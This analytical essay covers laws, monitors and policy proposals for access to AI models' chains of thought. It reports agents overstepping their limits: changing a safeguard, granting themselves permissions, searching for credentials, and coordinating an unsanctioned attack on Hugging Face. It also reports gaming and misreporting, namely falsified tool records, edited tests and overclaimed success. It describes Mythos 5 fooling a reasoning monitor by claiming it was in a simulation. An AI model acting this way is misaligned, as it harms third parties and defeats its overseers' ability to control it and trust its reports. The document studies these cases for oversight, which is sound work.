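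Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for its standard documentation and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". This is broad enough to include the raw chain of thought from a safety test or an incident. The developer risks a fine if it supplies wrong, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can use this power only to check compliance with the Act, so it can't request information simply to settle a customer's complaint.

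*Article 92* lets the European Commission evaluate the model itself if the information isn't enough or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The article mentions access through APIs, "further appropriate technical means" and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, is much more detailed. Under the regulation, access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

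The regulation doesn't mention chains of thought, but if a developer's employees can read the raw reasoning, the Commission can ask for the same access. It can also ask to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model, which should allow it to read activations, or to change a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can have the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity.

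This is the strongest right to a model's reasoning in any of these laws, but it has two limits. First, it gives access to the model, which may reason differently when asked to repeat an old task. To see the original reasoning, the Commission would have to request it under Article 91, and the developer might not have kept it. Second, when the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence but could make it harder to appoint the evaluators who know the models best from recent work with the companies.

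Developers that refuse access can face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, such as when there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can block a model's release before it opens formal proceedings.

### High-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are finished products rather than models. They include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, as well as AI in regulated products such as some medical devices. These rules could apply to a product built on a general-purpose model, but most of them haven't taken effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

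Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events". *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, describes these as events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. An agent's deletion of a file is plainly an event, but it is less clear whether the reasoning it wrote beforehand is one. A company whose product uses a hosted model would struggle to log that reasoning anyway, because it receives only a summary or an encrypted copy.

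Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, notes that deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must keep its logs for at least six months, and warns that personal data in them may conflict with data protection law. Logging raw reasoning would make this problem worse, since an agent working on a benefits claim is likely to write about the claimant.

**Transparency and human oversight.** Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. A clear summary and a well-timed warning could satisfy both articles, and neither requires the raw chain of thought.

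Teichmann argues that the duty to provide human oversight rightly falls on deployers, because they control how people use the system. That makes sense for decisions such as who can stop an agent. But if only the developer can read the model's reasoning, deployers have to oversee the system without it.

**The right to an explanation.** Article 86 covers most kinds of Annex III system. It gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer's decision is based on the system's output and seriously affects them. Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the text, which requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and to explain the main elements of the decision.

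A bank could meet this duty without the chain of thought, by telling an applicant that a model had scored the application and that missed payments were the main reason for refusal. Copying the chain of thought into the explanation might mislead the applicant, since chains of thought often omit factors that affected the model's output. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on AI and society, published an argument that the right to an explanation may have limited practical effect, partly because an equivalent right already exists in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

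The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation, well before the other high-risk rules take effect. Until they do, deployers may have few records to check their explanations against.

### State laws and a White House accord

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when the company uses it internally. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. A company can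 meet these requirements without recording, keeping or showing any chain of thought.

SB 53 bears on model reasoning less directly. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reading the model's reasoning might be the only way to notice such deception. But because the 15 days start at discovery, a developer that doesn't read the reasoning may never discover the deception and so never have to report it.

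New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It adds no specific duty to keep or disclose a model's reasoning.

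At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

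An auditor could learn a great deal from a model's raw reasoning, such as whether a developer's monitor covers all the activity it is supposed to. The deadlines themselves don't give auditors a right to read that reasoning. Access will depend on the standards and on each auditor's contract, and the companies are due to hire their auditors before the standards are ready.

### A regulator asks why an agent deleted a customer's records

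Suppose the online shop tells an agent to remove duplicate customer accounts. The agent deletes the account of a customer who shares a name with someone else, and with it her order history and warranties. In its chain of thought, it had written:

> Same name, different birthdays. Might be two people. Asking would hold up the whole batch. Delete the older one.

The shop's log shows the deletion, and the reasoning summary reads, "Removed a duplicate account." A regulator wants to know whether the agent missed the different birthdays on the two accounts or detected them and went ahead anyway, because the remedy depends on which happened. The agent needs better checks on its data if it missed them, and a rule that makes it stop and ask if it detected them.

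The table assumes that the agent's model poses systemic risk and that its developer has signed the Code.

| Law or commitment | What a regulator could obtain | Would it include the original reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Documentation about the model | No |
| Code of Practice | The Model Report, and a root cause analysis if this is a serious incident | Perhaps in extracts |
| Article 91 | Records the Commission needs to check the developer's compliance | Yes, if the developer kept it |
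| Article 92 | Access to the model to repeat the task | No, only new reasoning |
| Articles 12 to 14 | Nothing, because the shop's system isn't high-risk | No |
| Article 86 | Nothing, for the same reason | No |
| SB 53, and RAISE from January 2027 | The developer's published framework and reports | No |
| White House accord | Nothing by right | No |

Only the Commission can use Articles 91 and 92. A national consumer regulator would have to interest the AI Office in the case, and one deleted account is unlikely to be enough. If the agent had wiped 100,000 accounts, the developer might have to report a serious incident. For serious harm to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, the Code's deadline is 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved. The root cause analysis can come up to 60 days after the incident is resolved.

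The result would be different if the agent worked for a benefits agency that stopped the customer's payments because her file was missing. That system would probably be high-risk. From December 2027, the agency would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, and the customer could ask for an explanation. The agency might truthfully reply that the system had treated two claims as duplicates, but she still wouldn't learn that the agent had suspected the claims belonged to different people.

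A data protection authority might get further than an AI regulator, because the deleted account contained personal data. Under the GDPR, the authority can order the shop, and any company processing the data on the shop's behalf, to provide the information it needs to investigate. It should quickly ask the shop to preserve the encrypted copy of the agent's reasoning, if the shop received one, and then ask the developer to decrypt it. If neither company has kept the text, investigators can only repeat the task, and the agent might act differently the second time, for example by stopping to ask about the birthdays.

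## Using reasoning records to oversee agents

People can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent has already acted by the time it reports back. If it deletes a customer's account, a regulator can only ask why after the account is gone. The agent may also have worked for a long time without anyone watching. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes single runs of Claude models that lasted 10 to 34 hours.

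Someone who watches every step an agent takes may still not know why it took them. AISI put Astra in simulated security exercises where it could attack targets outside the intended scope. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). An observer who saw only these actions might think Astra had mistaken an automated reply for consent. But in some cases, its raw chain of thought showed that it knew the reply was automated. A clearer message might fix a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't stop an agent that knows it has no permission.

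### From capture to shutdown

A record of this reasoning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The developer needs to save the reasoning, the actions, their results and, though it is easy to overlook, the time of each step. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of the Hugging Face incident, used transcripts that gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate the action times and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

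An agent can often change files on the machine it works on, so a reasoning record stored there is weak evidence. The developer needs a copy that the agent can't write to.

A model usually reads reasoning records before any person does. In March 2026, OpenAI described using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its own coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor reviewed interactions within 30 minutes after they ended, classified each by category and severity, and alerted staff. A monitor that reads a session after it ends can help explain damage or stop a repeat, but it can't prevent the first harmful action.

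The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, and more. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a LessWrong post about the system, objected that this was a low bar and asked how the monitor would handle a model that tried to evade it. OpenAI's side replied that a model would first have to plan the evasion, and that monitors should notice the planning because models seemed unable to control their chains of thought. Six months later, Astra had far more of that control, so the reply is no longer very reassuring.

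When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use, both inside the company and among customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this has a "significant compute cost". The monitor reads the model's chain of thought along with its actions. For customers' agents, it works in real time and intervenes when it detects severe misconduct. Inside OpenAI, it can page staff, who can stop the work.

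OpenAI rates what the monitor finds on a scale from 0 to 4. Low levels cover behaviour such as overstating success. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as turning off a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that seem to belong to a broader misaligned plan.

Under rules that OpenAI adopted after the July incident, people who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives fully automatic shutdown as the eventual goal for severe cases. The 30-minute rule sensibly makes pausing the default when responders are unsure, but agents can do a lot in half an hour. In the first three hours after the main message board appeared in July, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, an average of about 200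 every half hour.

UK AISI also lists blocking a suspicious output, undoing it or having the model try again as alternatives to stopping the agent. These are easier to automate because a mistake is less disruptive than shutting down a whole job.

### When misconduct is rare

Automatic shutdown is difficult partly because most sessions are harmless. Suppose 500 of a million agent sessions contain serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Shutting down every flagged session would stop 450 bad sessions, along with 9,995 sessions without serious misconduct.

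- Real alerts: 500 × 0.90 = 450
- False alerts: 999,500 × 0.01 = 9,995
- Total: 10,445

Only 4.3% of the alerts are real, which means about 22 false alarms for each real one. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 1,741 hours, a working week for about 44 people. Someone who has just dismissed 22 false alarms may not read the next alert carefully. If the monitor stopped every session it flagged, it would interrupt nearly 10,000 harmless jobs. Yet it would score an excellent 0.89 on g-mean², the metric OpenAI uses for monitorability.

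The developer can make the monitor stricter or add a second one that reads only the sessions the first one flagged. In the table, the stricter monitor still catches 90% of bad sessions, which may be optimistic because stricter monitors usually miss more of them. The second monitor confirms 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones.

| Set-up | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Bad sessions missed |
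|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 1% false alarms | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% | 50 |
| Stricter monitor, 0.1% false alarms | 450 | 1,000 | 31% | 50 |
| Two monitors in sequence | 405 | 500 | 45% | 95 |

With two monitors, reviewers read less than a tenth as many alerts, but nearly twice as many sessions are missed. The calculation also assumes that the monitors make independent mistakes. If the same plausible excuse fools both, the second adds little. A comment on *How we monitor internal coding agents* says that several monitors, including older models, read each session, which may reduce this problem.

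OpenAI's early figures suggest that it sets a high threshold for alerting people. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the monitor read tens of millions of sessions in about five months and sent people roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest level. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of sessions would have raised at least 200,000 alerts over 20 million sessions. People can manage a small number of alerts, but that number doesn't show how many real cases fell below the threshold.

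#### Astra on 54,000 coding tasks

OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks shows the same need for ranking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, fewer than half as many as Sol. But the monitor also flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks (about 7,400) and 19.46% of Sol's at severity 1 or 2. At Astra's rates, a million tasks would produce about 630 severe flags and 136,000 minor ones. People could review all the severe flags, but probably only a sample of the rest.

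Neither model received a severity 4 flag. OpenAI says this level has only appeared in false alarms or in artificial cases used to test the monitor. Reviewers therefore have to take severity 4 alerts seriously even though none has been correct in real use so far.

The severe cases also need human judgement. In one, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and release them directly from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra changed the safeguard. The user had plainly asked for the release, but hadn't said that Astra could change the safeguard. In another, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour and fix failing checks on code. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement to approve each action. A reviewer can see the excess permissions from Astra's actions, but needs its reasoning to tell whether it considered asking first.

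Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, the only category in which it did worse. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra improved most on tests resembling the Hugging Face incident. On one such test, the share of runs with a substantial attack on forbidden systems fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra. The smaller drop on ordinary coding tasks is a better guide to what reviewers should expect, though OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

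### What the Hugging Face records revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity exercises. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Davies and Bearman call this arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents.

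Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Motives and knowledge

According to METR, the agents' reasoning indicated that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they had already worked out how to produce the expected answer by other means. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. From the outside, the attack looked like an attempt to steal answers, which is how The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause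 investigations* described it in July, following OpenAI's first account.

They were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version made no such check. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions, but agrees that many kept attacking long after they had the right answer. Better protection for the answers therefore wouldn't have helped with those agents, but training agents to recognise an impossible task and stop might have. OpenAI says it is now expanding that training.

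The records also show that agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then sent it a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, and it continued as if it had been authorised. Others refused, including one that wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Hugging Face's logs couldn't show this refusal because they don't record an agent that takes no action.

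Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported in July that outsiders wanted to know whether a "top-level agent" knew about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its values. The transcripts showed a different structure, in which OpenAI had launched the agents separately and some became coordinators by handing out work on the message board. Many agents then helped the group even when they risked failing their own tasks. An investigator who read only one agent's record could easily have missed this, so METR traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them.

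#### What remained uncertain

METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July. Most transcripts were missing small parts. At least 96 contained tool records that agents had falsified. These falsifications were all in small tests that were easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out subtler changes.

Some of the surviving reasoning was hard to understand. One agent wrote, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It was considering whether to replace a missing file, which would break a rule that only one agent could write to a shared store. The question makes sense only to someone who knows the agents' rules and what had happened to the file. When METR paraphrased such passages, it marked the parts whose meaning it had to guess.

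Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to generate well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained errors that they sometimes noticed only much later. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change with a misleadingly innocent description. The first copy of Sol to analyse this did not clearly call it deceptive, and a second suggested that the behaviour was less worrying because other agents had approved it.

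METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, six of them similar to ones METR had already proposed, and OpenAI set the dates it would cover. These terms excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, which paraphrases others. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. It calls the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms.

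These limits don't undermine the main finding about motive, which appeared in many agents' reasoning and fits their messages. But they make it risky to infer how often agents deceived anyone, or what a single agent intended when nobody read its full transcript.

#### Whether monitoring would have stopped it

OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors in July but wasn't running them on these evaluations. It later tested them on the records and found them very effective. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

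That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly for days. But the claim is about the system OpenAI had in August. OpenAI's retrospective review used monitors that it had improved using what it knew about the incident, and a known attack is easier to recognise than a new one.

Paging the security team would also have helped only if someone had acted on the alert. In late May, an internal team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They rebuilt the affected service and allowed the evaluations to resume. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop or restart a run, which address this failure more directly than a better monitor would.

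### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

The Decoder notes that METR had documented dozens of other such incidents across all the major AI companies, not only OpenAI. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. These four incidents are separate from the attack by Claude Mythos 5 during AISI's evaluation.

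Anthropic needed several searches to find the incidents. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. This search found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious.

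Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Claude Fable 5's classifiers for cyber misuse | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
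| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. This was the incident that worried Anthropic most, but the monitor that read the model's chain of thought missed it. The chain of thought contained repeated statements that the model was in a simulation, so the monitor treated the actions as harmless.

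Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. Their July report treated the incidents more as operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. In September they wrote that they shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Researchers changed their assessment partly because of experiments. They reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, and gave up only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual tool results to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Mythos 5's stated belief that its surroundings weren't real therefore seems to have served partly as an excuse to continue.

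In another incident, the written reasoning helped investigators find the cause. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions about scope would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 also needed a change in how it handled evidence. Anthropic could tell these cases apart only by checking the written reasoning against reruns.

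One safeguard against such excuses is to run a monitor that reads only the agent's actions alongside the one that reads everything, and to raise an alert if either flags a session. In the example with a million sessions, this could almost double the false alarms, to as many as 19,990. That is a lot for ordinary coding work, but probably justified for agents that can attack other computers.

### What businesses and other outsiders can oversee

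The online shop can't set up this combination for a hosted model that returns only summaries of its reasoning. If the shop uses Astra, OpenAI's monitor reads the raw reasoning, but OpenAI decides what is severe enough to act on. OpenAI's examples of low severity include overclaiming success, which is close to what the shop's agent did when it changed the test and reported that the test passed. Real-time intervention would probably not have stopped the agent, even though the shop went on charging the wrong price.

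The shop can still monitor actions in its own systems. A simple rule could alert the programmer whenever an agent edits a test instead of repairing the code as asked. The shop can also give the agent a policy on when to stop and ask. OpenAI tested such a policy in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes. The share of tasks with harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. These safeguards don't require access to the chain of thought, but they also don't show why an agent ignored the policy.

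Oversight gets harder when the shop's agent deals with a supplier's agent that runs on another company's model. METR could match messages to the reasoning behind them because one developer held the records of nearly all the agents in the attack. If the shop's agent and the supplier's agent agreed on a bad order, each developer would have only its own model's reasoning, and the shop would have none. The shop should at least keep the full text of the messages, with reliable evidence of which agent sent each one.

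Storing an agent's reasoning creates a privacy risk, because the reasoning may contain customers' names, staff messages or passwords that the agent came across. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, Astra used a service's secret key to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. A complete record of a similar real session would copy the messages into another database, which the developer would then have to protect from intruders and from snooping by its own staff.

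Deleting records early reduces this risk but can destroy evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic found its fourth incident, which had happened in January. A company that kept records for only six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems' logs, could have deleted the evidence before anyone looked for it. A developer could compromise by keeping records of ordinary sessions briefly and flagged ones for longer, and logging everyone who opens them. But nobody flagged Anthropic's incident at the time, so the developer would also need to keep records of high-risk work, such as cybersecurity tests, for longer whether or not a monitor flags it.

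*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI's monitoring left out a small fraction of internal use, from custom or local set-ups. METR found further gaps in October. To judge a developer's claim that it monitors its agents, an outsider therefore needs to know what share of all sessions the monitor reads and which kinds of work it doesn't cover.

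## Proposals to require transparency of reasoning

No law requires a developer to tell the public how much of its agents' work is monitored, or whether its next model will write down as much of its reasoning as the last one. Five main proposals would change this, and three appeared or changed after Astra's release.

The earliest proposal is *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a March 2025 essay that suggests giving different readers different amounts of a model's reasoning. That September, *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) examined agreements and laws that could stop developers from abandoning readable reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose regular reporting on their five conditions. A week after Astra's system card appeared, a group at Redwood Research published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*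 (2026). Six days later, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan published *The case for reasoning transparency* on the website of the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind.

| Proposal | What developers would do | Who would check | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Show more or less of the reasoning, depending on who is asking | Business users, researchers and regulators | Readers act on what they find |
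| Davies and Bearman | Report five indicators every quarter or with every model | Qualified outsiders who can read the raw CoT | Bad publicity, and evidence for new policy |
| Redwood Research | Report serial depth and evidence on monitorability, and publish a policy on risky designs | Third-party experts, about every six months | Bad publicity, and a policy to hold the company to |
| Shah and Dragan | Keep transparent designs, or show that a departure does no harm to monitoring | A regulator, if the commitment becomes law | No case for departing from written reasoning |
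| Delaney and colleagues | Keep reasoning readable under an agreement or a law | Verification bodies that governments would set up | Depends on the agreement or law |

### Which readers get the raw text

Under the tiered plan, businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full reasoning traces. Safety researchers would get enough data to test methods of interpreting models, and regulators of high-risk systems would get decision processes they can audit. A hospital's use of a model to plan treatment would presumably count as critical. The online shop's use of an agent probably wouldn't, even though the agent left customers paying the wrong price.

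Davies and Bearman would restrict access further, opening the raw text only to governments, accredited researchers, evaluators who work inside the developer, and independent verification organisations. Ordinary business customers would get only the published results. This seems better for routine reading, because a developer can hold a few dozen evaluators to a confidentiality agreement far more easily than thousands of customers, and wide circulation would bring back the pressure to tidy the text. However, a business harmed by an agent would have no reasoning to read. One compromise would be to let the business ask a qualified evaluator to examine the record for it.

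### Five figures for every model

Apart from access, Davies and Bearman want four kinds of test result. For legibility, a language model would grade chains of thought from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), after researchers had calibrated it against human ratings. For faithfulness, developers would report the results of hint tests, rewording tests, and tests that alter or remove the reasoning text, from before and after the later stages of training. For detection, they would report the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor and how the tested monitor differs from the one in use. For uplift, at least one test would involve biased reasoning, such as the belief that nothing is real, which misled Anthropic's monitor.

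A single average could still hide the worst cases. If 900 short tasks score 4 for legibility and 100 long agent tasks score 1, the mean is 3.7. Davies and Bearman therefore want a separate score for each type of task. But they would grade only the tasks that a model solves, which could leave out some of the most important reasoning. The July attack on Hugging Face arose partly from tasks that agents couldn't solve as intended.

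Davies and Bearman deliberately don't say which tests to use. Researchers they consulted advised them to specify only the information to be reported, so that developers could adopt better tests as they appear. As a result, companies' figures would stay hard to compare. They do ask for a shared set of threats in the detection tests, but the other indicators would need something similar before anyone could use them to rank models.

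### Reports on the design of unreleased models

Redwood Research would make developers report on far more models: every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that customers will never use. The July attack is a good argument for this, since most of the agents in it ran on an internal research model. Redwood also points out that a company can abandon a design more cheaply early in its development.

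Developers would mainly report opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without a readable step. They would publish the greatest depth among their near-frontier models in substantial use, and the depth of typical ones, preferably as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. Suppose a developer's method gives 10,000 steps for its own model and 5,000 for the open-weight model, a ratio of 2. A more generous way of counting might reduce these to 8,000 and 4,000, but the ratio would still be 2. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 had the same form, but without a published baseline.

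Evaluators might not need to see the design. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if staff also had a way to report false figures to the evaluator. This would protect trade secrets and make lying risky, because many people would have to keep the lie secret. It would work less well against an honest mistake that everyone at the company believed.

Depth is also an incomplete measure of hidden communication, because agents that share stored activations could pass each other a lot of unreadable information with only a small increase in depth. Redwood therefore wants companies to say whether their agents do this. As a further check, or as a substitute for depth, a company could compare a new design's effect on general ability with its effect on ability without a chain of thought. Suppose the two had always risen together on a common index, and a new design added 4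 points to general ability and 10 to ability without a chain of thought. The extra 6 points would suggest that the design specifically helps the model reason without writing.

Third-party experts would see the company's unredacted test results, check that the company had described them accurately and run their own experiments. Redwood wants some of these to be stress tests, in which testers push a model to conceal a task from its monitor and measure how often it succeeds. In others, testers would start from real misbehaviour and look for the largest reasoning steps that the model never wrote down.

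Each company would also publish a policy naming the designs it considers risky, the evidence that would clear them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would like each company to disclose roughly how much of its research computing and how many of its researchers it devotes to such designs. Redwood proposes no maximum depth, so a company could write a lax policy and fully comply with it, though it would have to defend that policy in public.

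### Limits on opaque designs

Shah and Dragan want more than reporting. According to Davies and Bearman, they want developers to preserve transparent designs, through commitments or possibly regulation, and to show that any departure from written reasoning doesn't reduce monitorability. They also want closer scrutiny of training that might reward opaque reasoning, which the five indicators don't cover. Shah knows the technical problem well, as one of the three researchers who defined opaque serial depth. But the DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, calls its essays conversation starters and says they aren't Google's official view.

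Shah and Dragan's rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a reporting rule would let OpenAI publish Astra's lower scores and release it anyway. If Astra is looped, OpenAI would have had to show that it was no harder to monitor, and by OpenAI's own results it would have failed. However, the rule would not cover an ordinary transformer that became just as hard to monitor, which could happen because OpenAI found that better pretraining also helps models to reason without writing.

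Delaney and colleagues treat preserving readable reasoning as a coordination problem. A design that doesn't reason in human language might perform as well at lower cost, so each developer could abandon readable reasoning for fear that a competitor will do it first, even if all of them would prefer to keep it. Whether developers need a voluntary agreement, a national law or an international treaty depends on the "monitorability tax", a term Delaney and colleagues use more broadly than OpenAI does, to mean the overall cost to a developer of staying monitorable compared with the benefit to society.

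Whether publicity deters a developer from switching to an opaque design depends on how much the design would save. For example, if it saved $30 million a month and a bad monitorability report cost the developer $10 million a month in lost business, the developer would still gain $20 million a month by switching, so publicity wouldn't stop it. If the design saved only $5 million a month, publicity would be enough. For savings between those amounts, a voluntary agreement might hold as long as every developer could check that the others were keeping to it.

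Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results in system cards, that governments prepare to verify compliance with future rules, and that outside researchers look for ways to monitor designs that don't use readable reasoning. They consider these steps worthwhile whatever the tax turns out to be. In a post about the report, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the three researchers explains that they concentrated on designs that drop the chain of thought entirely because activations are so hard to interpret. Astra became harder to monitor while still writing a chain of thought, so a ban on those designs would not have prevented the problem.

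*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes a test that doesn't depend on the model's design. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In Schulz's version, the developer first shows that the model has no dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, then shows that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought makes possible.

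For the first part, a developer might give a model 200 attempts at a dangerous task without letting it write out its reasoning. If it fails every time, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate under these conditions is below about 1.5%, provided the testers elicited its best performance. This part will get harder to show as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. A new model might complete a task that last year's model could not, and the developer would then need another argument for safety.

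### What developers have offered

OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases and has said that it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit". Outsiders could hold OpenAI to this only if they knew which measure the limit applies to, what the limit is and who decides when a model has crossed it. For example, AISI put Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought at 30.9 minutes. A limit of 20 minutes on that measure would have ruled Astra out, while a limit of an hour would allow a time horizon almost twice as long as Astra's.

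Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which released Astra, told journalists that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but wrote that broader interventions were necessary too. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, these include international coordination to enforce commitments to formal safety bars, which are conditions that AI development would have to meet. A minimum level of monitorability could be one of them.

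In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive also calls for legislation that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training (Amodei, 2026). He writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it. Evaluators working inside a company could read raw chains of thought without the text leaving its servers, so his plan would fit well with Davies and Bearman's.

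The Frontier Model Forum's advice is weaker, since it leaves companies to report results "as appropriate". In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the 2025 position paper, Korbak recommends that developers use measures of monitorability when they decide how to train and deploy models.

### Checking the figures

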